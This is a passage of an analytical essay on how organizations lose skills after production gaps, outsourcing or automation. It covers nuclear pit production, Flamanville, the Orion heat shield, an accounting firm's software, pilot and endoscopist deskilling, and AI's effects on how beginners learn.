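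The earlier period better shows what the lost knowledge cost. Los Alamos needed about a decade and well over a billion dollars to make its first few W88 pits, though part of that effort went into meeting modern environmental and safety standards and certifying the pits without the nuclear tests that Rocky Flats could rely on. Some of the skill may have been lost again after 2011. In June 2026 Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, said her designers were reading the original Rocky Flats build books to find out "what the secret recipe was", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*.

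A long production gap in the weapons complex doesn't always lead to such trouble, at least not publicly. In November 2026, NNSA approved Y-12 to resume making a metal alloy for warhead casings after 20 years of relying on existing stock. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) gives neither a cost nor an original deadline, so it is impossible to tell whether the restart was easy.

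### Welding at Flamanville

France built most of its nuclear reactors in quick succession during the 1970s and 1980s. It began the last of them, Civaux 2, in 1991, and did not start another until Flamanville 3 in Normandy in December 2007. The state-owned utility EDF expected to finish the new reactor in 2012 for €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late, and by then estimated the construction cost at €13.2 billion.

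Some of the worst trouble came from welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor building to the turbine. EDF had promised pipes of such high quality that the plant's design could rule out a break. In 2018 it disclosed that many of the welds fell short of this standard, and that some had ordinary defects that inspectors had missed when the pipes were made. Eight were between the two walls of the reactor building, where they were very hard to reach. In 2019 the French nuclear safety authority insisted that EDF repair them before starting the reactor. EDF then raised its cost estimate by €1.5 billion and delayed loading the fuel until the end of 2022.

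The French government and EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong with the Flamanville project. His report of October 2019, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, named a general loss of skills among the causes and singled out welding. The engineers who had run the earlier projects had mostly retired, and suppliers had few nuclear orders to practise on. France still had plenty of people who knew how to operate and maintain its more than fifty reactors, but that experience was of limited help in managing a huge building site or welding thick steam pipes to an exceptional standard.

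Folz gave at least as much weight to other failings. The first cost and time estimates were unrealistic. EDF began construction with much of the detailed design unfinished, and for years no single manager was fully in charge of the project. The reactor was a new and complicated model, and the rules for nuclear pressure equipment had changed shortly before work began. Even the problems with the welds were partly a failure of communication rather than skill, because the contractors had not received the special standard in full.

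As a rough comparison, China began building two reactors of the same model at Taishan in 2009 and 2010, when it was also building many others. The first was producing electricity in 2018, several years late, so the design was troublesome even for an industry in full practice. But Taishan 1 still took less than nine years, compared with seventeen for Flamanville 3. Differences in labour, regulation and management account for some of that gap, and China also benefited from watching France's mistakes. Lost practice plausibly explains much of the rest.

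### Avcoat, the Apollo heat shield

Avcoat, a resin filled with silica fibres, protected the Apollo capsules from heat as they returned from the Moon. It chars and wears away, carrying the heat off with it. Workers injected it by hand into each of the hundreds of thousands of cells in a honeycomb fixed to the capsule. The last Apollo capsule flew in 1975. After that, Avcoat was used only on small areas of the first space shuttles until NASA began to design Orion, its new capsule for flights to the Moon, about thirty years later.

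Avco, which made the Apollo heat shield material Avcoat, had become part of the Textron group. Textron put Avcoat back into production so that NASA could compare it with newer materials, and NASA chose it in April 2009. John Kowal, who managed Orion's heat shield, said the biggest challenge had been reviving the manufacturing technology so that the material performed as it had on Apollo. The formula had to change to satisfy environmental laws passed since then. The cost of the revival is hard to separate from that of the rest of the Orion programme, but the work does not seem to have delayed the capsule much.

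After a very long gap, the restarted process produced a heat shield that brought the Orion capsule back safely from its first test flight in December 2014. However, the filled honeycomb was weaker than engineers had expected, and later flights would be harder on it. NASA therefore stopped filling cells by hand and had the Avcoat cast in blocks, which technicians glued to the capsule.

On the Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, the new shield lost chunks of charred material in more than a hundred places. NASA investigated until late 2024 and found that the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let gas escape, so gas built up inside the blocks and cracked the outer layer. In December 2024 NASA postponed the next flight, which would carry a crew, from September 2025 to April 2026, partly because of the heat shield. It also changed the manufacturing process for later shields to make their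 permeability consistent.

Permeability resembles the impurity in Fogbank, but the case for lost knowledge is weaker here because NASA had recovered the old material and then had trouble with its own changes. Orion used a new way of making the shield and a new path through the atmosphere, which included a pause in the heating that the ground tests had not reproduced properly. An Apollo veteran might have been suspicious of the blocks, but had never seen them fly.

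### When a restart is easy

The length of the gap is a poor guide to how hard a restart will be. Lockheed restarted the C-5 after about twelve years at a fraction of its original cost, whereas the Astute designers struggled after a gap that was probably no longer. It matters more whether people kept doing closely related work during the gap. Lockheed was building other aircraft and making parts for the old C-5s. The French nuclear industry worked on existing reactors throughout its gap, which gave its welders and project managers little practice at building new ones.

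A restart is also easier if the organization can make the same thing in the same way. The aircraft companies RAND studied usually could, apart from some updated equipment. In the harder cases, a new design or new safety rules arrived together with a new workforce, so it is difficult to separate the effects of these changes from the effects of lost skill. The changes also made the lost skill matter more, because a team that has never seen the process run normally may be unable to handle a change that an experienced team could.

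Restarts are also harder when the maker can't fully test the product before it is used. An aircraft company can inspect and fly each aircraft before delivery, and fix what is wrong. But nobody can test a pit in a nuclear explosion any more, and a heat shield gets its only full test during reentry. The makers of such products have to show that the process itself is right, which requires understanding it much better. A restart can also appear complete years before anyone discovers that something is missing.

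### The restarts nobody tries

All these cases are restarts that somebody thought worth attempting. A company with no tools, suppliers or former employees usually designs something else instead of reopening its line. NNSA used old plastic from dismantled bombs when it could not make a replacement for the B61, and NASA has never put the F-1 engine back into production, so neither case appears in the statistics as a costly restart. The RAND averages therefore describe lines that looked promising enough to reopen, and they probably understate the cost of restarting a closed line picked at random.

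The proposals in the sample are also biased toward low estimates, because a manufacturer that hopes to win an order has good reason to promise a cheap restart. If the customer declines, there is no actual cost to check the estimate against.

Birkler and colleagues did some of this selecting themselves when they looked for production lines that the Pentagon might one day reopen. They examined 115 weapon systems and set aside 56 that were still in development or had production planned beyond 1995. Of the remaining 59, they judged restart a reasonable option for 35. An alternative looked better for 17 others, and nobody was likely to need more of the last seven. They had not yet assessed whether each restart would be practical, and they expected that test to shorten the list again.

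The well-known failures are a selected group too, because auditors and journalists seldom write about an ammunition line that reopened on time. But in several of them, unlike in the aircraft cases, governments went ahead however poor the conditions were, because they saw no good alternative. The United States could not decide that pits were too difficult and buy another product, and the Navy would not readily accept a substitute for Fogbank. For an organization that has to take work back, these cases are a better guide than restarts that a company was free to refuse.

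## How a gradual hand-off removes the means of reversing it

Rocky Flats stopped making pits in 1989, and nobody in the weapons complex could have missed it. Work often leaves an organization less abruptly. A company gives a contractor the simplest tasks and later some harder ones, or it installs software that does half of a job and, after an upgrade, most of it. At every stage some people still know the work, so managers can reasonably believe that they could take it back. The argument that they may be wrong has four premises and a conclusion:

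1. People keep a skill by practising it.
2. Each hand-off leaves the organization's people with less practice.
3. Taking the work back requires the skill.
4. Managers judge each step by what it would cost to undo that step alone.
5. A series of steps that all looked acceptable can therefore end where the organization can no longer afford to go back.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in 1966 as "the tyranny of small decisions". In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines a hundred consumers whose separate choices add up to a large change in the market. He argues that they would not necessarily have voted for that change as a single decision. But each consumer controlled only a small part of the outcome, while a company makes all of its own hand-off decisions and could add them up in advance. It would therefore take evidence to show that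 its managers consider each step alone.

### How far the premises hold

The records of shipyards, airliners and ambulance crews support the claim that skill depends on practice, though the rates are disputed. The claim is least true of know-how that somebody has written down and checked, such as the corrected drawings that made aircraft restarts cheaper.

Handing over work does not always reduce practice by the same amount. A company that hands over the routine cases and keeps the difficult ones may preserve most of its experts' skill, at least until it needs new experts, who usually start on routine cases. Checking a contractor's or a machine's results is also practice, if the checker works through them. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a study of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) point out that people can rely heavily on automation and still scrutinize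 what it does. The accountants had the time and tools to do so, but mostly didn't.

An organization can decide to resume the work before it has the skill to do it, because it can then hire people, pay a consultant or relearn the job. The premise is therefore safer if it requires only that somebody has the skill or can acquire it, at a price the organization can pay and in the time it has.

The evidence on how managers judge each step is mostly testimony. In *Restoring American Competitiveness*, Pisano and Shih (2009) report hearing managers justify outsourcing by saying they could always reverse course if the quality was poor, the savings disappeared or the work turned out to matter more than they had thought. In a follow-up article published by Harvard Business Review (2016), Pisano and Shih add that executives treat a plant proposal like any other investment and give little thought to what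 outsourcing may do to the company's capacity to innovate.

In 198 outsourcing projects studied by Handley (2012), companies that had evaluated their capabilities poorly beforehand tended to lose more of them, and those that lost more got worse results. These are correlations, and bad management could explain both the poor evaluation and the poor results. But they suggest that companies often fail to account for this loss in advance.

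### Putting numbers on a hand-off

The forgetting equation from the shipyard studies can show how small steps add up. With steady output, a yard's stock of experience settles in proportion to the number of ships it finishes each month. If the yard hands a share s of the work to a contractor, its stock eventually settles at 1 − s times the old level. Hours per ship vary with the stock to the power −b, so when the yard takes the work back they start at

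(1 − s)^−b

times the old figure. The table uses the standard 20 percent learning rate (b = 0.32) and a yard that used to finish ten ships a month with a retention rate of 0.96.

| Share of work handed over | Stock of experience once it settles | Extra hours per ship on taking the work back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 ships | None |
| 10% | 225 ships | 3% |
| 50% | 125 ships | 25% |
| 90% | 25 ships | 110% |
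| 99% | 2.5 ships | 340% |

The extra hours depend heavily on the learning rate. With the steeper curve Benkard estimated for the L-1011, handing over half the work would add 55 percent to the hours instead of 25.

Suppose the yard hands over a tenth of its original work at a time, and its managers consider only how much each step adds to the hours. The first five steps add between 3 and 6 percent each. The next three add 7, 10 and 14 percent, and the step from 80 to 90 percent adds 25. Together these increases more than double the hours, though a manager could defend nearly every one on its own.

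The stock also takes years to settle, so the managers will at first see a smaller effect than the table shows. If the yard stops work completely, 96 percent of the stock remains after one month, and a trial then takes about 1 percent more hours than before. After three years, 23 percent remains and a trial takes 60 percent more hours. The same lag applies if a yard hands off half its work. Its hours rise by about 7 percent after a year and eventually by 25 percent. An early trial measures skill that people built up before the hand-off, so it is a misleading guide to whether they could take the work back later.

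However, everything in the equation can be reversed. Suppose the yard that kept 1 percent of the work takes everything back and somehow builds ten ships a month. Its first ship takes 4.4 times as many hours as before the hand-off, but after a year its ships take about 35 percent more. The equation alone predicts a very expensive year or two, which some companies, but not all, could survive.

### What the equation leaves out

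The equation gives the same result whether the last tenth of the experience is spread over fifty people or belongs to one. In the second case, the organization can lose it all at once when that person resigns. If nobody else can teach the work, the organization then has to reinvent it or look for someone outside who can teach it.

Recruitment usually ends long before the experienced staff leave, and for years the lack of new hires does no visible harm because those staff are still working. Weapons designers take up to ten years to train, so a weapons laboratory would have to start hiring again up to ten years before its last good designer retired. Shih raised a similar concern in IndustryWeek about American aerospace, which he considered still very strong but close to losing a generation of workers to retirement.

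Suppliers need a certain volume of orders to stay in business, so one may close before its customer has handed off all of the work. According to MIT Technology Review, when companies outsource their manufacturing, suppliers close or move away, engineers learn other skills, and local colleges drop some of their training courses. A company that later wants to rebuild has to find suppliers and people with the basic training.

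An organization also needs people who can judge the work it has handed over. They write the specification, check the results and know whether a price is reasonable. Without them, managers may never learn that they have a reason to take the work back. Handley found that companies that had lost more of their capabilities also had more trouble building a cooperative relationship with the provider.

### An accounting firm drops its software

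The accounting firm is a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees that sells IT and accounting services. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), five years before the fuller study. Some of the firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. They had to work out how much value each asset lost every year, once for the client's accounts and again for tax. Under Finnish rules the two figures can differ, and the official guidance gives little practical help with the forms. If nobody reconciles the figures, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace.

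In 2008 the firm bought a program for this work. The accountants entered an asset's price and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the depreciation and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. When the tax office asked a question, the program often supplied an answer, which one accountant said she simply pasted into her reply. The accountants rarely looked at the program's explanations of its calculations, and they stopped checking its reports closely, although they were still legally responsible for them.

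As a precaution, the firm made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses and then trained the others. But another accountant recalled tuning out during these sessions because the program already applied the rules. Managers encouraged the rest of the staff to take outside training but didn't require it, and never tested what the staff knew.

In 2015, after seven years (the 2018 account says more than ten), management replaced the program and the main accounting system with a single new system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants struggled to say which features they would need because they didn't know everything the old program had done. The new system lacked the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, which the people choosing the features had called a luxury. The key user, unhappy with the change, soon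 left.

The new arrangement seemed to work for some months, until clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences, and one accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" they had to. The firm had passed an early test only because nobody there could recognize the mistake.

The firm called in consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the errors and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then began relearning the work by studying tax law and the old program's manual, copying its forms into spreadsheets to reverse-engineer the calculations, and looking up old client records they could still open. Managers held workshops on sample cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. The team leader called it an "excruciating" time. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the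 accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The researchers found this by chance while interviewing accountants about automation in general. They had no measurements of skill from before 2008, so they relied on people's memories. The first account rests mainly on three people who had used both systems. One of them had never done the work by hand, so she had never learned the skill rather than lost it.

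With those limits, the case is good evidence that people stop practising when a reliable machine does the work, and that they may not notice what they no longer know. It is weaker evidence that a hand-off can become impractical to reverse. The firm did get its skill back, but its vendor was still in business and the old program's records were still readable, advantages that others may lack. The firm had also handed over most of the work in one step, though the accountants gave up their own checks more gradually.

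### From circuit boards to whole computers

Pisano and Shih describe a hand-off with many more steps. In the late 1980s, American computer makers began paying cheaper specialist contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. The strategic risk seemed small because the American companies kept the designs and supplied detailed specifications, and making boards gave none of them an advantage over their rivals.

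The contractors earned very little on each board, so they asked for more valuable work. They took on more of the assembly, then whole computers, and then the management of the supply chain, since many of the parts came from Asia anyway. Next they did the detailed engineering for designs that the Americans had outlined. Notebook designers have to consult the factory constantly, and by 2009 the contractors both designed and made nearly all Windows notebooks.

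Each step strengthened the case for the next one. Once assembly had moved to Asia, it made little sense to manage the parts from America, and once the factories were there, designing notebooks far away from them was a handicap. The managers who gave up design therefore faced a different choice from those who had given up circuit boards. Even a company that tried to judge all the steps together at the start would have had to foresee how each one would affect the next decision.

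Companies that never decided to outsource also bear part of the loss. Pisano and Shih use the term "industrial commons" for the skills and suppliers that many companies in a region share. When a large company outsources, its rivals often have to follow to match its costs. Experienced people and suppliers then leave, and students choose other fields. Shih told Harvard Magazine that companies had let capabilities go because "they didn't matter to them individually at the time". When General Motors needed a lithium-ion battery for its Chevy Volt, it had to buy one made in South Korea. Rechargeable batteries had mostly developed alongside consumer electronics, which other American companies had largely stopped making years earlier.

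Pisano and Shih conclude that a country that stops manufacturing will eventually lose its ability to invent. Many economists expect the opposite, because moving production abroad frees people and money at home for new products. The Dispatch's *Everything You Think You Know About ‘Offshoring’ Is (Probably) Wrong* argues that offshoring can increase American capacity, jobs and innovation. Pisano and Shih noted one large exception, Apple, though they wondered how long it could last. Apple had outsourced the manufacture of its computers and phones but kept a first-rate design team in the United States by staying closely involved in choosing components and developing software.

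*Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* uses a change in Taiwanese law to examine the dispute. In November 2001, Taiwan began allowing its companies to make 122 more high-tech products, including laptops and mobile phones, in mainland China. The study compares electronics companies' patents related to these products with their patents in other product lines. Patenting for the newly allowed products fell relative to the others, as Pisano and Shih would expect.

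But the decline was almost entirely in patents for new products. Patents for production processes showed no statistically significant fall, although Pisano and Shih's reasoning implies that process engineering should suffer most when the factory leaves. According to the study, companies could still invent but had less reason to do so for those products, since cheap Chinese production let them compete on price. They also moved some research to related products, where patenting rose. The main result is strong when the comparison is with products that stayed on the forbidden list, but there was no significant effect when it is with products that companies had always been free to move.

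This is a serious problem for Pisano and Shih's claim about invention, but it matters less to whether a company can take production back, because patents don't measure the skill of running a factory. Many of the Taiwanese companies had also invested in their own production on the mainland, so they could keep much of the know-how inside the company, whereas the American notebook makers had given the work to other companies.

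### Relearning, hiring and losses worth their price

Relearning a skill is faster than learning it for the first time, as the aircraft restarts show, but this helps only people who once had the skill. At the accounting firm, the woman who had always used the program was learning fixed assets for the first time, while her more experienced colleague was relearning them. The longer a hand-off lasts, the more of the staff have never had the skill, and the more the organization has to rely on whatever records and tools it has kept.

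An organization can also hire the skill back, as the accounting firm did within months and Britain did with Electric Boat's help on the Astute submarines. Or it can buy a skill from a competitor. Pisano and Shih mention that Fiat agreed in 2009 to give Chrysler its technology for efficient diesel engines in return for a substantial minority stake in Chrysler.

Hiring experts works as long as someone else still does the work and is willing to sell their expertise. If a whole industry has handed the same task to the same few providers, the only experts may work for the company whose contract is about to end. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that such dependence gives the provider more bargaining power. Telling a good expert from a bad one also takes some expertise, and a single expert cannot supply everything a team knew together.

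The objection that some losses of skill are worth accepting is harder to answer, and it is often right. Few people with an automatic car need to change gears by hand, and keeping up a useless skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Pisano and Shih accept that the United States would still be largely agrarian and probably poor if it had never given up any kind of work.

A hand-off can save money even if the organization later reverses it. Suppose it cuts the annual cost of the work by a fifth for seven years, and taking the work back then costs an extra year's worth. The organization has saved 1.4 years' cost and spent one, for a net saving. If the hand-off had saved only a tenth each year, the organization would have lost money. To calculate this in advance, managers need to estimate the cost of reversing the hand-off from the point it will eventually reach. The cost of undoing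 only the latest step can be a severe underestimate.

The benefits and drawbacks of automation are also harder to weigh when an organization remains answerable for work it no longer understands, as the accountants did. Their manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency for the trouble (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). In the 2018 account, he said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work and that automation was "the way to go". He also saw the loss of the program as perhaps "a good return to the roots", because his staff could now tell whether a number made sense.

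## What automation does to the skills it replaces

The Finnish accountants lost track of their own work because the software did it so reliably. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the same problem in industrial plants in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable and inefficient. They then leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

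Operators who only monitor an automated plant find it hard to take over manual control. An experienced operator can bring the process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that this fine control deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong, and they start without a feel for what the plant is doing. In manual plants, operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel.

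Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person cannot check those decisions as they happen.

Bainbridge also expected the problem to grow with time. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but later operators would never have run a plant by hand. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

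In her paper, she argued from earlier research and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Later studies have measured parts of the problem. Experts may lose a skill they once had, beginners may never learn it, and people who can still do the work by hand may no longer be willing to. "Deskilling" usually refers to both losing a skill and never learning it. Researchers have to compare people with their own earlier performance to show a loss, and compare beginners who used the tool with beginners who did not to show a failure to learn.

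### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, but must be able to fly without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and scored how well the pilots kept to the assigned course, height and speed.

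The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival they missed 10 percent of their assigned altitudes when steering manually and 2 percent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. They had little practice at flying manually, as only two said they ever turned off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

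The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. In one part of the test, they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg of the route. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away) without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off, three went below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards.

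The researchers also disabled some warning systems without telling the pilots, and then gave the pilots false instrument readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often failed to act on it. When one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although another altimeter was correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

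Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade. The split Casner and colleagues found matches a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and retested them. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Bailey likewise found in the laboratory that people forget step-by-step procedures more easily than continuous skills.

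The pilots kept the bodily skill, which resembles Polanyi's example of cycling, but missed steps that were printed on the charts in front of them. They had lost the habit of looking at the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. This fits poorly with the idea that the knowledge hardest to write down is lost first.

The study's main limit is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no record of how well the pilots navigated before using flight computers, so they inferred a loss from the pilots' reports of strong early training and no recent practice. The sample was also small, with sixteen volunteers. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which may mean that following the computer's work preserves the skill, or that inattentive people navigate badly.

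### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

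Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

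Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies they did without it afterwards. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by 31 percent. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors rushed or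 tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might have changed their habits instead.

After the AI arrived, doctors in the study who were using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. This adds to the doubt, because randomized trials have found that such systems raise the rate by about eight percentage points on average. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the rate with AI should have been higher than the old one. The low rate suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

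Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it, and called for trials. One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, published June 2026), followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

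| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started, so the trial found no clear evidence that the doctors had lost skill or, as the researchers had hoped, learned from the AI. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower than before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The trial could have missed a smaller loss.

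The study has other weaknesses. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the Polish effect may fade after the AI is removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. It covered 4,712 patients and found no decline in the rooms without AI. This complicates the explanation, because doctors there were also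 moving between assisted and unaided work. However, the study was not randomized, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right. The distinction between a habit and a skill matters for a restart because a doctor who has only become less watchful can recover quickly, while one who no longer recognizes an adenoma has to be retrained.

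### Beginners who get the answer without the skill

The evidence on beginners is stronger because researchers can assign them to a tool at random before they know the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had to learn Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

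The group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

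Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, the programmers kept thinking about the code, for example by asking only about concepts, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. The highest-scoring group had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. In the other three, the programmers left most of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the stronger or more curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

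The trial covered one short session followed immediately by a quiz, so it cannot show how a year of such work affects a junior programmer. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions in a chat window. Newer tools can carry out whole tasks by themselves, which makes it easier to finish a job without learning from it.

Trials in education show a similar pattern over longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without a GPT-4 tutor. Those with the tutor scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and left no detectable deficit on the exam. In another trial, of 120 people, those who had studied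 with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

Fan also explains why such losses could go unnoticed. Companies that run AI assistants can see millions of conversations and the resulting work, but not whether the users could do the work alone. Trials measure that, but only on small groups. So nobody knows whether AI is reducing learning across a whole population, and Fan does not claim that it is.

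When an organization wants to take work back from automation, beginners who never learned the work are a worse problem than experts who are out of practice. Someone has to teach the beginners from the start, as with an accountant who has never calculated depreciation by hand.

### Unwillingness to work without the tool

People can also keep a skill but decline to use it. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, discovered this by accident while studying how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The experiment randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, and an earlier round had found that AI slowed them down. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, February 2026).

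According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the new round covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. Those who had also taken part in the first round finished tasks an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR judged the figures unreliable. If people hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, the experiment will underestimate how much AI helps.

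The refusals show what the developers preferred, but nobody tested whether they could still program well without help. Someone who expects a tool to save hours of tedious work has good reason not to work without it, just as an accountant would turn down a job that banned spreadsheets. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave the developers another reason to decline.

Workers' unwillingness to do without automation still makes it harder to take work back. A company that wanted its programmers to manage without AI might have to pay them more, or lose some of them to rivals that allowed it. Money or an emergency can overcome unwillingness overnight, but neither can restore a lost skill that quickly.

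Workers do not always want automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought skill gave operators status and confidence that they could take over from the machine. The developers in METR's experiment kept control of their projects and chose which parts to automate, so they had less reason to resent it.

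### Fewer openings for beginners

Beginners can learn a job only if somebody hires them. Junior staff often learn by doing the simplest work, which is also the easiest to automate. Fan mentions several recent economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way junior workers acquire tacit skill. An employer benefits from the automation immediately, but the shortage of experienced people comes years later and may also affect other companies. This resembles the loss of the shared skills that Pisano and Shih called an industrial commons.

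Studies from 2026 disagree on whether AI is reducing young people's employment. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

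These results could all be true, since one is about employment and the others are about hiring, in three different labour markets. But they have different implications for the supply of experts.

If the American gap lasts and AI is the cause, exposed occupations will have fewer experienced people in ten or twenty years, but they may still have enough to teach beginners. If a profession takes on a fifth fewer beginners every year and nothing else changes, it will have a fifth fewer experts after a working lifetime. That is a shortage, but it leaves plenty of people to learn from. Skills are more likely to be lost in a small specialty, such as nuclear weapons design, and in any job where the remaining beginners no longer do the work that used to teach them.

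The French figures suggest that employers are keeping the experts they have and hiring fewer people to replace them. If so, a company could return automated work to people fairly easily today but could find it much harder in fifteen years. The fall in permanent contracts also matters because employers have less reason to train people who will soon leave.

The Canadian result weakens the case against AI, but it is only partly reassuring about skill, because a young person who fails to find a first job during an ordinary slump misses the same practice. Hiring should recover after a slump, though, while jobs lost to automation may not come back. None of the three studies measured young workers' skills, so a future shortage of experts can only be inferred from them.

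### From single workplaces to whole societies

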